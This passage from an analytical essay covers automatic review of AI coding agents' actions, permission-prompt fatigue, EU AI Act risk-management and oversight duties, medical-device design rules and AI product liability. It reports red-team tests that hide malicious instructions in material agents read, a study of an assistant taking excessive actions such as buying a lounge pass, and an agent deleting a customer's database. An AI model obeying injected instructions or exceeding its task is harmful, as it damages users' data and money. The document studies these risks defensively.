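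Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review. Anthropic paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack both products with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. With Auto-review, 5.83% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 19.03% without it. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but these models resisted more than 99.9% of attacks without it, so most of the gap between the two products came from the models and not the reviewers. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review and released newer models.

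Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and it is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). By that August, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks turned off, so for many users the realistic alternative to automatic review was no review.

### What the alternatives cost

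| Design | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | The user's time and attention | The user approves a dangerous command |
| Sandbox | Setup, and exceptions for some tasks | Damage inside the limits, or limits that are too loose |
| Separate test and live data | A second database and a publishing step | The user approves an update that erases data |
| Checkpoints | Storage | Leaks, payments and sent messages |
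| Automatic review | Extra computing, and some harmless actions blocked | The reviewing model misses a dangerous command |

Suppose a team's agents request 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a user spends five seconds on each prompt. Answering a prompt for every action would take about 14 hours, and users as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch one or two of the dangerous ones. At the published rates, automatic review would catch about nine, but it would also block about 40 harmless actions. After one of those blocks, the agent can usually try again without involving the user.

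A user who read all 10,000 commands carefully might catch all 10, but someone who can give them that much attention could probably have written the code. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for such a user, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that people read permission prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to review all 18 blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions. Another group saw only the 10 that an AI reviewer had sent back to them, including all seven excessive ones, and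 blocked 53.9%. The difference could easily be due to chance. Eighteen prompts are also too few to tire anyone out, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a programmer would respond to the hundredth prompt of the day.

People in a third group wrote rules in advance and could allow or forbid whole categories of action, such as spending money. For 114 of their 140 rules, they chose to have the assistant ask each time. When the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it two times out of three.

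## European rules that put design before instructions

Replit voluntarily separated its test data from its live data after its agent deleted a customer's database. For some AI systems, European law will require companies to look for design changes like this before they rely on instructions.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts design before instructions only for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. Others are high-risk because of their purpose, such as selecting job applicants or assessing credit. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act calls the company that develops and sells a system its provider, and an organization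 that uses the system in its work a deployer.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

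### The order in Article 9

Article 3 of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The definition resembles the ISO/IEC one but also covers misuse by other AI systems, so it could include an agent that sends the wrong kind of data to a hiring tool.

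The intended purpose depends on the provider's advertising as well as its instructions and technical documents. This makes it harder for a provider to disclaim a use in the manual while its salespeople promote that use.

Article 9 requires a provider to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to update the evaluation with data from systems already on the market. The provider must then reduce the risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and add controls where appropriate for risks it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk has to be acceptable.

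This is close to the engineers' ranking, but the wording is unclear about misuse. One paragraph requires measures against the risks identified in intended use and doesn't mention misuse. Another requires providers to use design to reduce all the risks they have evaluated, including those from misuse. A provider that wanted to do as little as possible could cite the first paragraph. The second is a better guide, because making companies evaluate risks would have little point if they could then ignore them. No court can settle this until the duties apply.

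The Act's recitals explain its articles but aren't binding. Under recital 65, reprinted by the German data protection firm DATUREX, providers don't have to carry out "specific additional training" to deal with foreseeable misuse, though the recital encourages them to consider it. This could refer to training the people who use the system or training the model itself. If it refers to the model, the recital treats one of the main ways to change how an AI system behaves as optional.

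### Instructions and awareness

Written instructions are still mandatory. Under Article 13, they must cover the system's accuracy, the measures for human oversight, and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger people's health, safety or rights. A provider that has described a misuse in writing will find it hard to claim later that nobody could have expected it. But the instructions are for the deployer, such as a hospital, and its doctors may never read even an excellent manual.

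Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. Providers must also enable the people overseeing these systems to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. The evidence on awareness isn't encouraging, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when researchers planted errors in the AI's suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the measures have to work, because the Act requires effective oversight. That interpretation is sensible, but a regulator would have trouble enforcing it because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong decision doesn't prove that someone relied on the machine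 too much.

Records could help. If they show that a loan officer approved 200 recommendations in ten minutes, three seconds each clearly wasn't enough, whatever the officer was thinking. But the bank sets the officer's workload, so the provider may not be to blame. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 puts the duty on providers even though deployers control many of the causes of automation bias. They think deployers should share the duty, partly because the Act already requires them to assign oversight to competent, trained people.

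Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This friction should catch more errors than a warning would. If each person missed 30% of false matches and they worked independently, together they would miss only 9%. If the second person mostly trusted the first, the figure would be closer to 30%. The rule exempts police and border authorities where the law considers two checks disproportionate, although a false match there could lead to an arrest.

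### When a written exclusion counts

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and written terms help decide whether a system is high-risk. Suppose a company sells a general office assistant whose usage policy bans customers from screening job applicants with it, but the company's records show that 5% of business customers do so anyway.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, a ban in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples or marketing promote the banned use. The limits have to be clear and consistent in all the company's materials.

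But a company that does all this can apparently avoid high-risk status even if it knows that customers ignore the ban. The intended purpose decides the classification, and the draft treats foreseeable misuse as outside that purpose by definition. Article 9, which requires a company that openly sells a hiring tool to consider how customers will misuse it, therefore doesn't apply to a company that bans use in hiring, and the Act doesn't require that company to design against hiring uses it knows about.

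Under Article 25, a customer organization that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider normally has to help by providing technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. An organization that ignores this ban may therefore lack the information it needs to fulfil its new duties.

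This is reasonable if an employer deliberately builds a hiring system on a model whose maker has forbidden that use, but harsher if one employee pastes a few CVs into a chat window. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of a company whose staff screen CVs with Microsoft's Copilot despite a hypothetical ban. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realizing it. The assistant's maker could prevent many such cases by having the software recognize a batch of CVs and decline to rank them, but the Act gives it little reason to do so if it has clearly excluded that use.

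### Systems that can do almost anything

Foreseeable misuse is harder to define for a general-purpose system because it has no single intended use. DLA Piper (2026) sets out the argument that the user, not the provider, determines the purpose of such a system. That reading would move most of the responsibility to customers, and it is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends.

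Under the Commission's draft, by contrast, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for nearly everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. The provider would then have to manage the risks of using it for hiring, lending and marking exams, among other things. Most providers will presumably prefer to write exclusions, so the draft could lead to longer and more consistent usage policies without changing what the systems do.

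The draft isn't binding. The consultation ended in July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

Even a strict final version would not cover many of the conversations that have led to lawsuits against chatbot companies. A teenager who talks to a general chatbot about suicide isn't putting it to a use the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring or credit. The Act has separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, and makers of the most capable models must meet extra requirements on large-scale risks, including risks to public health. Those duties don't require design to come before instructions, as Article 9 does.

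### What medical device makers already do

Makers of medical devices have worked under a similar order of priorities since the 1990s. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) requires them to reduce risks first through safe design and manufacture, then protective measures such as alarms, and then safety information and training. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, uses the same order. The regulation requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, which is more demanding than the AI Act's test of technical feasibility.

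It also has a rule on use error, such as pressing the wrong button or misreading a display. The maker must reduce the risks that come from the device's layout and surroundings, and consider what users know and can physically do.

To show that they have done this, makers usually follow another standard, IEC 62366-1. They list the tasks in which a mistake could hurt someone and watch people attempt them with early versions of the device. After fixing the problems, they run a final test in which representative users work with the finished version under realistic conditions. Observers record errors and near misses and ask participants what went wrong, so the maker learns whether people follow the instructions.

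These tests are small. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. An error that 10% of users make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 participants (1 − 0.9¹⁵), but an error that 1% make has only a 14% chance. Short tests are also poor at detecting overreliance, because people may check the AI's answers carefully on their first day and stop after months of correct ones. Makers of AI devices therefore also need records from real use.

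Device makers have long argued over whether safety information reduces risk. Under an annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, they were not to claim any risk reduction from information they gave to users. Many in the industry objected that some instructions obviously work, since a surgeon who reads that a device is not sterile will sterilize it.

The 2019 edition deals with this by letting a maker count an instruction as a risk control if it tells users how to avoid harm, as "Confirm every result" would. A statement that some risk remains, such as "AI can make mistakes", would not count, because it gives users nothing to do. The maker must also verify that its controls are effective. This is a good compromise, since a maker can count an instruction as a control if it has evidence that people follow it.

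### A diagnostic aid, step by step

Suppose a company makes an AI system that looks for tumors on chest scans, and its manual tells clinicians to confirm every result. In this example, with invented numbers, the system analyzes 100,000 scans a year and gets 2,000 wrong. Clinicians catch 90% of the errors when they examine the scans independently and none when they don't.

Like many medical devices, the aid needs an outside assessment, so it is high-risk under the AI Act. The instruction to confirm doesn't change this. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, human involvement has no effect on the classification under the Commission's draft.

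If every clinician followed the manual, 200 errors would get through. But when the company tests the aid in several hospitals, it finds that clinicians examine only 60% of the scans independently. The other 40% contain 800 errors, all of which get through. Clinicians also miss 120 errors in the scans they do examine, so 920 get through in total.

1. The company starts with the design. It finds that many errors come from types of scan it never tested, so it makes the software decline them. This removes 5,000 scans and 800 of the wrong results. Clinicians read the declined scans unaided, as they did before they had the software.
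2. It then adds a guard. Clinicians have to record their own reading before they can see the AI's, and a second clinician looks at any disagreement. The share of scans that clinicians examine independently rises to 90%.
3. Last, it improves the information. The new manual gives error rates for different kinds of tumor, and the company trains the clinicians. A further test finds that the share rises to 92%.

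| Situation | Wrong AI results | Scans examined independently | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manual's assumption | 2,000 | 100% | 200 |
| Actual behavior | 2,000 | 60% | 920 |
| After the design change | 1,200 | 60% | 552 |
| After the guard | 1,200 | 90% | 228 |
| After better information | 1,200 | 92% | 206 |

If the company had relied on the manual's confirmation requirement to report a residual risk of 200 errors, its figure would have been badly wrong. It can credit better information with preventing only 22 errors.

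If recording a reading takes 20 seconds, the guard adds about 530 hours of work for clinicians each year across the remaining 95,000 scans, or roughly an hour and 40 minutes for each of the 324 errors it stops. That seems worthwhile when the error may be a missed tumor. Some clinicians will probably start typing "normal" without looking, so the company should also record how long they spend on each scan. If the typical time falls to two seconds, the guard has stopped working, and the company has to revisit the design.

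Device makers dislike following both sets of rules. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI got an exemption while medical devices did not. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework, so that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Makers would still have to put design first, because the device rules already require it. But the explicit duty on automation bias might no longer apply to them, and that duty matters a lot for a device whose main output is advice.

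### Who pays when someone gets hurt

The AI Act regulates companies before an accident, while the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) deals with compensation afterwards. The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025, according to Law360, so this Directive will be the main European liability law for injuries caused by AI products.

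The Directive resolves one of the disputes in *Raine* by treating software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. A company can't avoid the Directive's rules by calling its chatbot a service. But the Directive doesn't treat information as a product, so a company could argue that a harmful answer is information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though a health column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A diagnostic aid is easier to classify as a product than a chatbot that gives the same bad advice in conversation.

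A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. Under recital 31, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, which is close to the majority's position in *Martinez*. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse under the recital, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behavior of children.

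EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the Commission's 2022 proposal included "use and misuse" in the article itself. The final article mentions only use, and misuse appears in the recital. A manufacturer could argue that lawmakers weakened the rule on purpose, but the recital is clear enough that this argument will probably fail in ordinary cases of inattention. Another recital limits foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and companies will surely cite the word "lawful" when a user was speeding or stalking someone.

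Under the Directive, written instructions protect a manufacturer least when the victim is not the user. If a clinician skips the check and a patient is harmed, the maker of a defective diagnostic aid can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the clinician, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the clinician or hospital. In *Benavides*, the driver's fault reduced Tesla's compensatory damages by two-thirds. Under the Directive, a carmaker in the same position would owe the victims full compensation if the car was defective.

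An injured user's own carelessness can still reduce the award, even to nothing. Terms of use can't reduce it, because the Directive forbids contracts that limit or exclude liability to the injured person.

The Directive also gives companies less reason to avoid keeping records of misuse. Courts must presume that a product is defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to. They must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule, including a logging rule, meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The company can try to rebut either presumption. Breaches of the AI Act's high-risk duties could eventually trigger the second presumption, but those duties will not yet apply during roughly the Directive's first year.

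The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss or the loss of data used for work. Nippon's legal bills and Jason Lemkin's deleted business database wouldn't qualify. It also excludes free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the result.

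### The American proposal

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would also treat AI systems as products. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, developers would be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Businesses that deploy a system would be liable if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it.

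The bill keeps the American separation between design and warnings, whereas the European Directive has one test of defectiveness that takes both into account. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* says that injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could all sue, and that suits could cover harm from before the law passed. The law firm questions whether covering earlier harm would be fair. A company can't redesign a product it sold two years ago, though a company that hosts its own chatbot could have changed it at any time.

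The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it does not appear to have become law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in August, included only one enacted law, which covered a different subject. For now, what happens to an American company whose users ignore its instructions depends largely on which state's law applies.

### Cost and vagueness

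Companies complain about the cost of the European rules, and on the AI Act they have a point. The Commission was late with its guidance on high-risk systems, and more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The technical standards are late too. Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission itself believed the delays were making compliance more expensive than it had planned.

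Most of this is a complaint about late and overlapping paperwork, not about the cost of putting design first. Testing whether 15 radiologists follow an instruction might take half a day of each radiologist's time. At an assumed €150 an hour, their time would cost €9,000, which is very little compared with the cost of developing a medical device. Redesigning the product after a bad result could cost far more, but that is when a redesign is most justified.

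The other common complaint is that the meaning of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is unclear. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the definition depends on an intended purpose without making clear whose intention counts, but Article 3 defines the intended purpose by reference to the provider. A better objection is that the definition is circular, because misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it may result from reasonably foreseeable behavior. The Act doesn't specify how common or predictable that behavior has to be.

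This is a real difficulty for a new product with no users, but less of one for a company that hosts its own system, because behavior it has already recorded thousands of times is plainly foreseeable. The Commission plans further guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements. A few worked examples with numbers would help companies more than another postponement. One could cover a provider that knows a third of its users skip the check.
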